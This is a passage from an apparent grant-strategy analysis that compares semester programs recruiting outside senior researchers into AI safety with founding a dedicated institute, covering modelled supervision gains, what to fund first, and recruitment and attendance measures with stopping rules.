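S counts only people from outside the field, so the model already leaves out senior researchers who move from one safety employer to another. The objection to institutes is that most of their senior hires are moves of this kind. If the institute recruited nobody from outside, its gain at six years would fall from 12k to 8k, still more than the gain from four programs with an r of 5%. If it also trained only two juniors who would not otherwise have become independent, its gain would be 2k, which would hardly justify the effort.

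Moving a senior researcher to an institute can still add supervision if headcount limits have kept their current employer from hiring juniors. The researcher may go from supervising one junior to supervising four. Before paying for a move, funders can ask candidates how many people they supervise now and how many they would like to supervise.

The model also leaves out the value of ideas, and producing ideas is a large part of what programs are for. At six years and an r of 5%, the institute is ahead by 10.7k, which happens to equal the supervision that field seniors give up to attend the programs. The programs would therefore match the institute if the research they produced, beyond what the institute's staff produced, were worth as much as that supervision.

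One good idea could be worth far more than that. AI safety has no agreed measure of progress comparable to the error rate in quantum computing, and a program that found one would justify the 10.7 years. But the 1996 meeting where sceptics and optimists argued over that error rate lasted four days, and a three-day workshop for 32 senior safety researchers takes only about 0.4 years of their time. The prospect of new ideas therefore favours short workshops over semesters, except when an idea needs months of joint work, as a difficult proof often does. Short workshops also suit a short horizon, because people can use an idea at once, while a new supervisor needs years to make a difference.

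### What to fund first

On these numbers, the best first purchase is the mixed design with part-time field seniors. The funder would pay for two programs in the Bay Area or London, each with ten outside seniors who stay for the semester and eight safety researchers who come one day a week. The programs would use only 1.1 years of the safety researchers' time. Even if r falls from 20% to 15%, so that three outsiders join, the design gains 12.9k at a six-year horizon and 4.9k at a four-year horizon. If the horizon is one year, the field loses 1.1k.

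The money for bridging posts should be in place before the invitations go out, because a professor deciding whether to learn a new subject will want to know what happens after the semester. The programs should also open within months, as MAISI's first semester is due to do, because a two-year lead time would use up a third of a six-year horizon.

An institute is the better choice for a funder who expects a horizon of seven years or more and has a university willing to pay the professors. If the horizon is under about two and a half years, even the part-time design loses supervision. The money would then do more good paying for short workshops and for managers who free up existing supervisors' time.

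### What to record, and when to stop

The funder should write down the measures before the first invitation goes out, and somebody other than the organisers should do the counting.

| When | Programs and bridging posts | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Outside seniors who spend at least a day a week on safety; days that field seniors attended; mentors' evaluations of fellows | Share of senior staff from outside AI safety; supervisors' evaluations of juniors |
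| Two years | Outside seniors who supervise at least one junior on a safety project; the same count for applicants who couldn't come | Juniors who chose their current project themselves; the same count for candidates who just missed a post |
| Five years | Outside seniors still in the field; former fellows who supervise others | Former juniors who supervise others, there or elsewhere |

Time is measured from the end of each program or the opening of the institute. Mentors can evaluate fellows with the standard form that employers suggested to MATS. If a fellow's next employer fills in the same form a year later, the funder also learns whether the mentors' judgements were accurate.

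Subtracting the comparison group's count from the two-year count of outside seniors gives S, and doing the same with the five-year count of juniors gives G. An outsider should count as having joined only after supervising someone, because many professors will say they are interested in AI safety, and some will mention it in a grant application, without going on to work in the field.

One program is too small to judge by recruitment alone. If r, the chance that an outsider joins the field, is really 20%, there is an 11% chance that none of ten outsiders joins. If r is 5%, that chance is 60%. With twenty outsiders, the chances fall to 1% and 36%. So a funder should not cancel the second program just because the first recruited nobody. Poor attendance is a better reason to cancel, because the funder can see it immediately. If the field seniors came to fewer than half of their days, the outsiders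 had little chance to learn from them, and the second program will probably have the same problem.

After both programs, the funder should use the six-month count to decide what to do next. If none of the twenty outsiders is spending even a day a week on safety, the funder should stop and release the money for bridging posts. If one or two are, the programs will have added some supervision, but less than the institute in the model, so the next grant should go to an institute or to an existing centre that will hire them. If three or more are, the programs are doing at least as well as the institute would, and the funder can pay for another round.

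Turning the programs into an institute makes sense if four more conditions hold at the two-year mark. At least three of the outsiders should have joined and be able to work in the same city. Someone who can attract others should be willing to direct the institute full-time. A university or another employer should have agreed to pay the senior salaries after the grant ends. The horizon should still look like seven years or more. The institute may not need to be a new organisation. IQI became part of a larger centre in 2011 and continued as one of its four main activities.

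An institute also needs a stopping rule that applies before the money runs out. If it spends $6 million at IQI's rate, the funder must decide after about two and a half years whether to renew. If all the senior staff came from other safety employers and no junior has yet chosen a project alone, the funder should let the grant end and use the remaining money to honour the juniors' contracts.

A change in the horizon, H, can alter any of these decisions, but forecasts move too often for a funder to react to each one. Recalculating once a year with the newest estimates from both groups of forecasters would be enough. A change matters only if H crosses one of the thresholds, at roughly two and a half and seven years. If AI companies or governments agreed to slow down, the horizon could lengthen, and an institute that looked too slow in November 2026 might then be worth founding.
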